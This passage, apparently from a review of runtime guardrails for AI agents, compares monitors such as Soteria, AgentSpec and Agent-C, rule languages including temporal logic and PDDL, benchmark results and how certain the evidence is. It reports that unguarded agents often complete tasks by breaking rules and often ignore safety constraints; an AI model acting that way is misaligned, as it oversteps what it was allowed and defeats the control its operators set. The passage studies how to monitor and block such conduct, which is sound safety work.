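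On airline tasks, the researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, an unverified plan gave a success rate of 32%. Verifying the plan left this unchanged, adding sub-plans raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rates for the same four setups were 44%, 46%, 50% and 60%. Verifying the plan in advance added little by itself, and agents that had a plan to return to coped well with being blocked. These results are much better than those in the Verifier Tax study, but the two studies used different language models, rules and versions of the benchmark.

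Soteria's lead over the other methods may be smaller than it appears in the table. Most results come from a single run per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, an existing guardrail system, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was still clearly better at preventing violations, since AgentSpec's conformance was 91% in that test.

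Agents can also complete fewer tasks when the rules are enforced. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the tasks without guardrails, often by breaking rules, and 19% with Soteria. For Haiku 4.5, the share fell from 16% to 9%. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria was roughly two to seven times as expensive to run as an agent without guardrails, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

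### Rules, temporal logic and PDDL

AgentSpec, published in 2025, uses a simpler language. Each rule names an event (such as a call to a certain tool), a condition to test, and what to do if the condition is met, such as block the call. Other monitors use temporal logic to express rules about the order of calls. Both kinds of language differ from PDDL mainly in that they don't describe what the calls change.

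| Task for the monitor | Event rules, as in AgentSpec | Temporal logic over calls | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a deletion without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a precondition |
| Require a backup before a deletion | If the condition can look up earlier calls | Yes | Yes, with a fact or `sometime-before` |
| Require the agent to read a file again after writing it | Not by blocking single calls | Yes, but a monitor can confirm it only later | Yes, with `sometime-after` |
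| Require a refund amount to come from a lookup | With custom code | With an extension, as in Soteria | Only with extra facts |
| Forbid any call that loses the last copy | With a rule for every such tool | With a rule that covers every such tool | Yes, with `always` |
| Notice that closing the service is too early | Only with a rule for this case | Only with a rule for this case | Yes, with a planner |

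If an agent has few dangerous tools and each needs only a simple check, event rules are easier to write and review. PDDL is worth the extra work when different tools can cause the same harm or when an early action can block a later one, as long as the domain describes the effects correctly.

A monitor also needs rules that match the tasks. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec's developers reported that it prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and took only milliseconds per rule. When He and colleagues translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format for Soteria's tests, AgentSpec's conformance ranged from 47% to 93%. The translation, rather than AgentSpec itself, may have caused some of the violations.

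Agent-C uses temporal rules to restrict the language model while it writes a call, so the model can produce only compliant calls. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's conformance from 84% to 100% and its task completion from 66% to 71%. Replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one may therefore avoid some of the loss in task completion that blocking causes.

### How certain the evidence is

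Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a system from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. Seven claims were rated Very Low, meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These include the verifier tax and the claim that monitors based on temporal logic reach 100% conformance in closed domains. The other two were rated Moderate, but neither is about whether blocking works. One is that no tested agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models usually write temporal logic with correct syntax.

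The ratings are also fairly generous. The review starts each claim at High and lowers the rating for weaknesses, although GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The review's claim about the verifier tax is "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe completion), but the study's own figures do not show a reduction.

Two newer benchmarks are further evidence that agents often complete tasks without following the rules. In one, the best agent both finished the task and followed all safety constraints in fewer than 40% of cases. That benchmark did not test a monitor that blocks calls, so it didn't measure the effect of blocking.

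The review's 38 studies did not include Soteria or LOGIV. The evidence for them would probably also rate low by the same criteria, because each result comes from a single study, mostly on simulated tasks.
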